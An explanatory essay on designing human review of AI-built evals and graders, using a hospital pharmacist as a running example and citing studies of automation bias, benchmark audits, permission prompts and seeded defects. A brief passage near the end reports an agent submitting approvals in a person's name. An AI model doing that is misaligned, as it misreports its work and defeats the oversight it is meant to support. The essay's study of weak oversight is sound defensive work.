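A task audit can remove unsolvable cases, but it may not reveal which bad attempts have passed. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such attempts in programming benchmarks. For each passing attempt, an agent lists the task's requirements, looks for one that the attempt may violate and writes a new test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the attempt fails it. A second agent then rejects any test that demands something the instruction did not ask for.

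The method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. Counting those as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. It rejected 7.6% of passes on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid this weakness.

Yao and colleagues also tried to find the same faults with less auditing. When an agent could read only the task, its tests and the reference solution, it wrote new tests that caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full method had rejected. When agents could also audit up to three attempts per task and reuse the resulting tests on the rest, the figure rose to 72.4%. Most of the gaps in the graders became visible only once an output had slipped through them. This counts against relying on someone's approval of a grader's specification, however carefully they read it.

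The cheaper version cost about 15% as much as the full one but was much less discriminating. The full method had rejected only about half of the attempts that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous instructions, which someone would still have to resolve. Both versions depend on agents' judgements and on the reference solution being right. If the reference answer is amlodipine because of an assumption the coding agent made, a new test will count as valid only if it accepts amlodipine.

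This approach would catch only some of the pharmacist's problems. It prevents unfair demands by allowing only tests that the instruction supports, so it can't enforce the hospital's unwritten requirements. Suppose the grader checks only that the expected medicines appear, and it passes a list that also contains an invented one. An agent could justify a test that rejects the extra drug, because the instruction asks for the patient's medicines. But if the list says "mcg", the reviewing agent would have to throw out a test for "micrograms", because nothing in the instruction requires that wording.

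### Judgements with no answer to check against

An auditor's findings can be checked against maintainers' repairs and reference solutions. Agents have also attempted work where such checks are scarcer, including building whole evals. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Marks, trentbrick and colleagues described an agent that builds evals of a model's behaviour. They tested it on models with implanted flaws, and according to their summary, 88% of its evals measured what they were supposed to. By December 2025, Anthropic had released Bloom, an open-source tool that generates evals of any chosen behavioural trait.

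A success rate of 88% is good for a team that builds dozens of evals and can discard the bad ones, but it is less reassuring for the hospital, which is building only one. The researchers also knew which flaws they had implanted, whereas the pharmacist does not know in advance what is wrong with her assistant.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark for a type of judgement that is even harder to check. It tests whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic explains that human judgement has to serve as the right answer, and that people often disagree, so the benchmark concentrates on comparisons where they agree. The best model chose the researchers' preference in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

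With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing. A reader commenting on the post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the models used little computing and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. But the test left out pairs on which researchers disagreed, which should have made it easier, and the models still did badly.

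Deciding what an eval should measure can be a judgement of this kind. For the pharmacist's eval, the decision depends on how staff will use the lists and which mistakes they would catch themselves.

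## Whether reviewers catch errors or approve what they are shown

If an agent cannot be trusted to decide what an eval should measure, the pharmacist has to decide, and her approval protects the hospital only from the faults she notices. Suppose four of the forty cases are defective. If she finds three in four defects, one bad case stays in the eval. If she finds one in seven, three or four stay in, and the hospital has an expert's approval for nearly the same eval as before.

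### Why the approval rate says little

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it in a way that could have led to rejection. The approval rate is a poor guide to whether this happened, because good work also gets approved at a high rate. In this invented example, two pharmacists each review the same 100 cases, five of which have a wrong reference answer.

| | What she does | Defective cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | Approval rate |
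|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist A | Works out each list from the transcript, then compares it with the reference answer | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Pharmacist B | Skims each case and rejects those with untidy formatting | 0 | 5 | 95% |

Pharmacist B sent five cases back, but she rubber-stamped the doses, because nothing in her examination could have led her to reject a wrong one.

The hospital learns more from the approval rate if it knows how many cases are broken. If 30 of the 100 cases were broken, a reviewer who approved 95 must have missed at least 25. Nobody knows how many cases are broken in a new eval, so the hospital could measure a reviewer's performance only by planting known errors.

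Several causes can lead a conscientious reviewer to approve a defect. They need different remedies, and more than one may affect the same review.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking for errors. The pharmacist might approve a wrong dose because the agent proposed it, although the transcript in front of her gives the right one. She might also overlook a missing drug because no automatic check flagged the case.

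*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people working with imperfect automated aids. It found both kinds of error among novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. Decision-support software usually improved performance overall, but when its advice was wrong, it raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

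An experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

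| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions may exist because the right ones helped people, and a test with a simulated product cannot measure how often doctors make such errors at work. But the radiologists had the same evidence as the supposed AI and were experts in reading it. The pharmacist would be in a similar position when checking an agent's reference answer against a transcript.

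Reviewers probably also rely more on a suggestion when it is hard to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. They caution that few of the studies they reviewed tested the effect statistically against a control condition. The pharmacist can confirm that the doctor said "ramipril 10 mg" by glancing at the right line. To confirm that the list omits nothing, she has to read the whole consultation, so she would be more tempted to rely on the agent for that check.

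### Anchoring on a draft

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to stay close to its starting point. A colleague's draft can have this effect, so anchoring does not require trust in machines.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. The paper's own experiment shows how much people can miss when they see the recommendation first. In it, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. Some had help from a simulated AI, which listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested substitutes, with reasons. It was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it left the main source of carbohydrates off the list and suggested replacing something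 else.

People without the AI's help picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on meals that the AI got wrong. Those who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation were right only 8% of the time, although the missing food was visible in the photograph. Anchoring and trust in the AI probably both contributed, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

An expert faces the same difficulty when an agent's list of criteria omits a requirement, and explanations of the listed criteria may not help her notice the omission. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and seldom examine what it says.

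### Rare defects and repeated approvals

A reviewer's attention can also lapse when few cases contain faults. This differs from approval fatigue, in which the number of decisions makes a reviewer less careful. The pharmacist could lose vigilance after twenty faultless cases, or tire of approvals even if every third case had a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, and that neither expertise nor simple practice overcomes this. A pharmacist who reviews cases between prescriptions would be at risk of missing faults.

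Recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a study of coding. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

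The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits approval fatigue but also loss of vigilance, since each tester had seen only harmless commands until then. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, so people who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click. Even the early rate is low, which suggests fatigue was not the main problem.

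Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, in which an automatic check now decides on most commands. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people might be more careful with their own files. Product usage gives some reason to doubt that, since users approve 97% of permission requests and start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips the requests. Most requests probably concern safe commands, so the 97% would be weak evidence without the experiment.

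Users reject plans far more often than commands, turning down 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans give them more to disagree with and come up less often. Some rejections may just be requests for a different approach, so the figure does not show that users find 39% of plans defective or that they catch the defects. It does suggest that people will use a chance to object when they have a view on the question. The pharmacist is likely to give more thought to one question about whether discontinued drugs belong on the list than to forty requests to approve a file.

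### Not knowing enough to object

A rested and suspicious reviewer can still approve a defect if she lacks the knowledge to recognise it. The radiologists' results suggest that knowledge matters a lot, since the most experienced resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. Giving the pharmacist more time with a grader's code would help little, because she cannot read it. She needs to see something she can judge, such as the list the grader rejected because it contained "1000 mg".

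Conversely, a person adds little to an automatic check when the task needs no special knowledge. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Adding the testers' blocks to the check's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would add more with the hospital's unwritten rules, which the machine could not check.

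### Users who push back

People who work with coding agents are not always so compliant. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Including interruptions, the figure was 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of prompts. These rates come from sessions with Claude Code, the same product whose users approve 97% of permission requests.

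The two findings are compatible because they describe different stages of the work. A permission request comes before the agent acts and concerns a technical step, while pushback usually comes after the developer has seen a result they didn't want. The most common type of user in *SWE-chat* was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting the agent's output. This behavior adds to the case for showing the pharmacist results as well as plans.

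But users can object often and still miss errors. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept with sessions in which people and the agent shared the writing. Users pushed back at similar rates in both, yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, against 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the scanner can miss weaknesses or raise false alarms. Still, a developer can see at once that a button does nothing, while a security weakness, like most defects in a grader, is harder to notice because the program still works normally.

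The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters working on public projects, and a language model classified their messages, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Other evidence also suggests that correcting an agent is different from reviewing its work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises studies of proposed code changes on public projects. Many AI-written changes received no review, and when people did take part, they were often steering the agent rather than independently checking what it had submitted. The AI-written changes that people do review can take more work than human-written ones. Another of those studies examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

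Agents rarely ask clarifying questions, so much of the work of noticing problems falls to the user. If it is unclear whether "hold the ramipril for now" removes the drug from the list, the agent will usually pick an answer and carry on, and the pharmacist then has to discover that the instruction could be read two ways.

### How people screened SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows what a large, careful human review can achieve. The original SWE-bench used faults that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. An AI system is given the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Some reports omitted essential information, and some tests rejected correct fixes.

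In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to find the bad problems in SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's team had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately labelled each of 1,699 problems, rating from 0 to 3 how underspecified the report was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more or flagged another major fault. This rule removed 68.3% of the problems, including some that were probably sound. OpenAI chose the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

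The original review of SWE-bench Verified missed many defects, even though the reviewers did not simply approve what they were shown. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. OpenAI had selected these 138 because its o3 model failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate for all 500 is probably much lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed.

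The published figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of flawed problems caught in the 2024 screening. The developers rejected about 1,160 problems and passed about 539. If 16% of those 539 were flawed, about 88 flawed problems got through. Even if every rejection was justified, the developers caught at most 1,160 of 1,248 flawed problems, or 93%. The true share must be lower if some of the rejected problems were sound, as OpenAI believes, or if the unaudited problems contain further flaws. A review can therefore find most of the defects and still leave about one in six approved items defective, if enough of the original items were flawed.

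Two of the missed flaws show why the reviewers might have overlooked them. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. The tests match the original programmer's solution, so someone who reads the two together has to imagine a different solution to notice the flaw. In the other problem, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the report describes only one. The reviewers had time to get to know each project but were not necessarily experts in it, which would have made such gaps harder to spot.

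The later reviewers also had better evidence about where to look. In 2024, GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a failure usually meant the model was too weak. By the time of the later audit, models could solve most of them, so repeated failure was a reason to suspect the problem itself.

A pass doesn't prove that a test is fair, because the model may have seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the report did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. This is less likely with the pharmacist's private cases, but an agent that wrote both the transcript and the assistant's instructions could accidentally make them match in a similar way.

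### What makes reviewers rely less on the machine

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with their meal photographs. Some participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Others saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and others saw it only after waiting 30 seconds.

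When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who never saw the AI's suggestion. The share who followed the AI's mistake fell from 64% to 48%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. But deciding first has a practical advantage for an eval, because the expert's own answers can also be used to test the grader.

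Forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it, because the AI was usually right and forcing also made some people less likely to benefit from its good suggestions. Whether forcing is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the pharmacist wrongly questions a sound case, it takes a few minutes, but accepting a wrong reference answer would do the hospital much more harm, which is a reason to use forcing.

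People also found the forcing designs more complex. Participants generally liked and trusted the AI least in the conditions where they were least likely to follow its mistakes. A team that chooses its review tool by reviewer preference may therefore pick the one that makes reviewers least careful.

The benefits also varied with people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got better at the simpler task of spotting the right ingredient. A short, concrete question may therefore help a reluctant reviewer more than a long form that only an enthusiast would fill in thoughtfully.

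These were members of the public earning $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and a pharmacist with a professional duty to patients may behave differently. Accountability seems to help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight-simulator experiments in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In another such experiment, researchers warned some people about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and they did better than those who received no warning. That result is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training and instructions, unless a warning reduces the bias without removing it. A warning takes little effort, so the hospital could give one anyway, but should not rely on it.

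A second reviewer may not help if the two decide together. In the same flight simulations, crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. OpenAI's developers rated problems separately, and one severe rating was enough to discard a problem, so nobody could talk a colleague out of an objection. Two pharmacists who each mark the lists alone should catch more errors than two who look at the agent's answers together, although both could still miss the same error.

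When OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one separately, forming their own opinion from the instruction, tests and reference solution before they used the machine's analysis. In parallel, investigating agents examined the same tasks, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. OpenAI reports that the engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken, while the agents and the researcher judged 200 broken. They differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents and the researcher in 4.1%.

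The engineers may have found more because they judged first, but five of them reviewed each task, and they may have been too strict. They also knew that every task had already aroused suspicion, which would have kept them alert. The pharmacist will not have that advantage with most of her forty cases.

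## What the review screen should show and ask for

OpenAI's engineers formed their own opinion of each SWE-Bench Pro task before they read the machine's analysis. A review screen can have the pharmacist work in the same order. It can also leave out the code, ask her about one thing at a time, and require more than a click for approval.

The coding agent that builds the eval can also build the review screen. Husain and Shankar offer a skill for this called build-review-interface, and Kortix's *build review interface* gives its full text. *Should I build a custom annotation tool or use something off-the-shelf?*, on Husain's website hamel.dev, advises teams to build their own tool unless they have to coordinate dozens of reviewers. It estimates that teams with custom tools make improvements about ten times faster, but this is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement.

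### Cases in a form the expert knows

The skill tells the agent to make a page that shows one trace at a time, with buttons for Pass, Fail and Defer, a box for notes and a counter. Emails should look like emails and tables like tables. The pharmacist would see the consultation as a dialogue and the assistant's answer as a medication chart, without any JSON. The assistant's standing instructions and the technical records of its tool calls are collapsed until she opens them. The agent then takes screenshots to look for leftover code, and runs a script that presses every button, reloads the page and checks that her marks are still there.

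This is all practitioner advice, and nobody seems to have tested it against a plainer screen. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks inside a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard to design evaluation criteria. A familiar layout reduces the need for that knowledge but does little about the repetition.

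Making the display easier to read can also hide defects. If the page turns "50 mcg" into "50 micrograms", the pharmacist won't see the abbreviation that her hospital forbids. The page should change the layout without changing the assistant's words.

The transcript should also stay plain, with no highlighting, until the pharmacist has given her answer. The skill suggests putting key details such as names and dates in bold, but if software bolds the medicines in a transcript and misses one, she may miss it too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that people made more wrong decisions when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when they had no suggestion, whether the AI gave a label, its reasoning or highlighted text.

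### Her answer before the agent's

When the pharmacist checks a reference answer, the screen at first shows only the instruction and the transcript. She types the list she would write, and the page saves it before showing the agent's version with the differences marked. The agent should treat each difference as unresolved, since she may have missed a line. For a long consultation, she could enter a shorter answer before seeing the agent's version, such as the number of medicines the patient should take from now on.

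The experiment with meal photographs left open whether this order matters. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers asked 278 people to rate four products from their Amazon descriptions, then showed them an AI summary of the customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary influenced people more when they saw it first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only the reviews could change an opinion people had already formed from the other source. Participants often underestimated the summary's effect on them, so the pharmacist can't rely on noticing that an agent's answer has influenced her. Rating a dog leash is very different from checking a dose, but in both tasks people can read a machine's version before or after the original material.

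Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. When the AI in *AI Knows Best?* showed only a wrong label, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time, and members of the public 76%. Tedious material may make this worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes questions that a careful person could answer correctly alone, but where people seemed to use even wrong suggestions to skip the reading. Searching a long consultation for a missing medicine is that kind of task.

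Adding more explanation does not remove the need to hide the agent's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which more detailed displays changed how often people followed the AI's advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. People overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer. A screen that only makes the pharmacist more suspicious could therefore do harm, which is another reason to send her back to the transcript when she and the agent disagree.

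Some practitioners advise showing reviewers the automatic grader's verdict. For example, hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) includes a design that places the verdict next to the trace. This layout suits a developer looking for faults in the product, but it is poor for finding faults in the grader because the reviewer sees the verdict she is supposed to be testing.

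### TerminalWorld's blind audit

*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this order to audit an AI-written benchmark. Its system took 80,870 public recordings of people working at a command line and turned some of them into tasks, each with an instruction, a reference solution and tests. It kept 1,530 tasks that had passed three automatic trials. The reference solution had to pass every test, doing nothing had to fail every test, and an incomplete solution had to fail at least one. These trials can't show whether a task captures what the person in the recording was trying to do.

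Three of the researchers each audited the same 150 randomly chosen tasks. For each task, a reviewer first saw only the original recording with its title and description, and wrote one sentence saying what the person wanted. The reviewer then opened the generated instruction, solution and tests, and rated the task as faithful to that intent, drifted from it, or unrelated to it.

| Reviewer | Faithful | Drifted | Unrelated |
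|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 135 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 133 | 15 | 2 |
| Majority | 136 | 14 | 0 |

The reviewers agreed well, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.67. Some of the drifted tasks had lost the main goal and kept only a minor step. In others, a side effect had become the goal, or a mock-up had replaced the real work. A rate of 14 in 150 implies about 140 drifted tasks among the 1,530, but with a sample of that size the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 230.

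The audit had no comparison group that saw the generated tasks first, so it can't show how many more drifted tasks the blind order revealed. The reviewers were also judging their own benchmark and may have been lenient. But the procedure can catch tasks that are consistent but don't test what was intended. QUEST's inspectors had no way to detect these, because a reviewer needs an independent idea of what a task was meant to test.

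The pharmacist can follow the same procedure wherever the agent has built a case from something real. Suppose a ward complained that the assistant had listed a drug the doctor had just stopped. She reads the complaint and writes "the list must leave out stopped drugs". If the agent's case tests only the spelling of drug names, she will see that it doesn't test what the ward complained about.

### One criterion at a time

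With the build-review-interface skill, reviewers give one verdict on the whole trace, but three of EvalGen's nine participants found it hard to keep every criterion in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. A single verdict and a note are enough while reviewers are still discovering how the assistant fails. When they are testing graders, they need to mark each criterion, because they can't tell from a single Fail which grader should have caught the problem.

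*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) used the finer method with physicians who were checking an AI system for hospital care. The physicians first edited the rubric for a case while the AI's response was hidden. They then graded the response on each criterion and gave a short reason. Hiding the response stops reviewers from adjusting the rubric to suit an answer that reads well, but reviewers also often discover criteria by reading the answer. The pharmacist's screen could hide the assistant's list at first, then let her add criteria after seeing it and label them as later additions.

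For each list, the screen shows a question such as "Is every dose right?", and the pharmacist answers Pass, Fail or Defer. The agent uses her answers to calculate how often the grader for that question passes good lists and fails bad ones. One EvalGen participant wanted different tolerances for different criteria, because some "must absolutely pass". A tick box for marking such criteria would let the pharmacist hold the weekly methotrexate grader to a stricter standard than the layout grader.

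### The trace beside the grader's reasoning

Once the reviewer has marked a list, the screen can reveal the grader's verdict and reasoning next to the assistant's trace. Trivedy recommends this comparison from experience. Szymanski and colleagues observed teaching experts who found that the criteria became more concrete when they saw the chatbot's answers beside an LLM judge's ratings.

If the pharmacist and the grader disagree, the screen should ask where the mistake lies, because each answer calls for a different response from the agent:

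- If the assistant is wrong, the agent leaves the failure alone.
- If the case is wrong, the agent rewrites the transcript or the reference answer and shows her the result.
- If the grader is wrong, the agent repairs it and reruns it on the stored outputs.
- If she misread something, the agent records her new mark and keeps the old one.

The grader's reasoning will help the expert only if she can check it quickly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that AI hints improved people's judgement when they made the right answer easy to verify, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. She can look up a reason like "Line 41: the doctor stops the ramipril", but not one like "The list is clinically appropriate".

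The screen should also show the reviewer outputs that the grader passed. When participants in the EvalGen study looked through the table of verdicts, all but one scanned each grader's column for failures and checked whether those were fair. This uncovers good answers that a grader rejected, but not bad answers that every grader accepted.

### When to show code and when to show results

One participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues would read a grader's code if it was about ten lines or less, and would otherwise look at its results. Three of the nine participants, all programmers, wanted to see the code for each candidate grader and choose for themselves.

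That is a sensible dividing line, because results show only how a grader has scored past outputs, while simple code lets a programmer predict how it will score new ones. A programmer who reads a simple text search can see that it would pass "stop warfarin 3 mg", even if no output has ever contained those words. Few readers can follow a long script closely enough to predict what it will do.

The pharmacist should see only results. Since she can't read the grader's code, the agent can write some answers that are hard to grade and run the grader on them. If the right answer is metformin 1 g twice daily, these might include "1000 mg twice daily", "1 g once daily" and "stop metformin 1 g". She marks each answer right or wrong before she sees the grader's verdict. If her mark differs from the grader's, the agent fixes the grader and keeps the example as a permanent test. If the hospital has a developer,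 they can also read the short graders.

### Which cases come first

Practitioners disagree about the order in which reviewers should see traces. hamel.dev recommends starting with traces that an automatic check has flagged, while Kortix starts with a random selection. The Error Discovery skill that Husain describes picks each new example based on what the reviewer has already marked.

Reviewers find defects fastest in flagged cases. The agent can flag a case when two graders disagree about it, when no system has ever solved it, or when it appears in the agent's file of uncertainties. But reviewers also need some random cases, as in error analysis, to estimate how common defects are.

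Suppose the hospital's eval has grown to 400 cases and the agent flags 40. The pharmacist reads all 40, plus 20 chosen at random from the other 360. She finds ten defects among the flagged cases and one among the random ones. If one in 20 of the unflagged cases is defective, they contain about 18 defects, which brings the estimate for the whole eval to 28 in 400, or 7%. Simply dividing the 11 defects she found by the 60 cases she read would give 18%, which is too high because she read all the flagged cases but only a few of the others. The 7% estimate is rough, since it relies on a single defect in the random sample, but without that sample she would have no basis for estimating the defects among the unflagged cases.

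The screen should mix the two groups and hide the flags while she reads. Otherwise she may relax whenever a case arrives without one.

### Which verdicts an edit changes

A small change to a criterion can alter verdicts the expert was not thinking about. When Chopra and colleagues watched practitioners refine scores through a chat tool, one wanted a local change, but the model rescored everything. Another expected a broad change, but it affected very few records.

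The researchers' own tool, Attune, shows a plan before it rescores anything, then lists the records whose scores changed. In one example, a clinician drags a patient with breathing difficulties from the lowest severity group to a higher one. Attune then moves two similar patients up too, and the clinician can check whether they belong there. Participants also each scored three to eight records themselves, mostly ones where they disagreed with Attune, and used these to check whether later edits brought Attune's scores closer to their judgement.

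Participants said the plans made changes feel predictable, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether the plans helped them catch more mistakes. Chopra and colleagues suggest that this predictability may have encouraged people to combine several edits rather than more cautiously make them one at a time. Participants also wanted to reword the definition of a criterion, but Attune only let them add or delete criteria. One wanted to edit the proposed plan directly, which Attune also did not allow.

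The agent can run the old and new versions of a grader on the same stored outputs and show only the verdicts that differ. If the grader is an LLM judge, the agent should also run the old version twice, because some verdicts may change by chance. The pharmacist marks each changed verdict as intended or not, and the new version takes effect only after she has done so. Making one edit at a time lets her see which edit caused each change.

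### A reason or a correction in place of an approve button

A correction gives the agent much more information than a click on Approve, which doesn't show what the reviewer examined. If the pharmacist can change "mcg" to "micrograms" directly in the assistant's list, the agent gets a wrong version and a right version of the same entry.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) shows how an agent could use such a pair. It includes instructions for a model that turns experts' comments on documents into criteria. Each criterion must describe a problem observable at a particular place in the text and include at least one concrete pair of examples. If the model applies the wrong one of two similar criteria, it has to narrow that one and strengthen the other. For the pharmacist, the new criterion might read "Spell out micrograms in doses, so 'levothyroxine 50 micrograms' and not 'levothyroxine 50 mcg'". The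 agent would then show her which verdicts the new criterion changes, in case the agent has generalized too far from her correction.

Plans need a different prompt, because there may be nothing to correct yet. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. Others considered what-if questions about how the result would differ if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, and combining the two may have been no better or even worse.

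The pharmacist's screen could therefore ask one question about each plan, such as "What does this plan assume about drugs the patient has stopped taking?" This is an extrapolation, because the experiment concerned writing. She should not have to write a reason for every plan she passes, because she would probably fill forty compulsory boxes with "looks fine". A committed mark is enough for a pass, but a failure needs a correction or a sentence of explanation.

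### Who decided what

An approval has little value if nobody can tell who gave it and what they saw. An eval-review skill listed on SkillsMP, a directory of skills, saves a file with the run's identifier, the number of cases reviewed and a comment for each case. The skill's template gives the reviewer's name as "human" and leaves one of the comments blank. A colleague reading that file later could not tell whether a pharmacist or a developer did the review, or whether the blank meant the reviewer found no fault or never opened the case.

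Nagar and colleagues stored an identifier for each physician and the times they worked. An eval's record should also include the version of the case and grader, the reviewer's reason, and whether the agent's answer was already visible. Software should write this record from the reviewer's own login. Otherwise, an agent can submit approvals in a person's name, as happened at the fintech startup. If the agent later changes a case, the software can cancel the approval and return the case to the queue. The times are useful because forty passes in four minutes suggest that nobody read the transcripts. Common sense and a few projects' practice support keeping such a record, but no experiment has tested whether it improves reviews.

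### Planting errors to measure the review

Even with a good screen, the hospital doesn't know how many defects the pharmacist has missed. It can estimate the number by planting known errors, called seeded defects. Anthropic did something similar when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session.

Suppose the pharmacist is about to review 100 cases. A colleague secretly alters ten sound ones, perhaps by changing a dose, deleting a medicine from a reference answer or putting back a drug that the doctor stopped. The pharmacist finds six of the ten planted errors and nine real ones. Her sensitivity to the planted errors is 60%. If she finds real errors at the same rate, the nine she found are 60% of the total:

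estimated real defects = real defects found ÷ share of planted errors found = 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

About six real defects therefore remain. Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate, as ten bad lists did for a grader. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 29.

The calculation also depends on the planted and real errors being equally hard to find. A dose that is ten times too high is easier to spot than a consultation that no real patient would recognise. If the pharmacist finds 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the 9 real defects she found are out of 30, and she has missed 21. The best errors to plant are therefore copies of real defects from earlier reviews. An agent can invent others, but they will be limited to the kinds it can come up with. No planted error can test whether she would notice that the whole eval has the wrong purpose.

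The reviewer should know that the set contains planted errors, but not where they are. This is fairer to her, and the prospect of finding something may keep her attentive. It also means the result measures how well she performs when she expects errors. Afterwards the software has to restore the original cases, and it should block the eval from running until it has.

### The pharmacist's review session

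The pharmacist now sits down to review the forty cases, four of which contain errors planted by a colleague.

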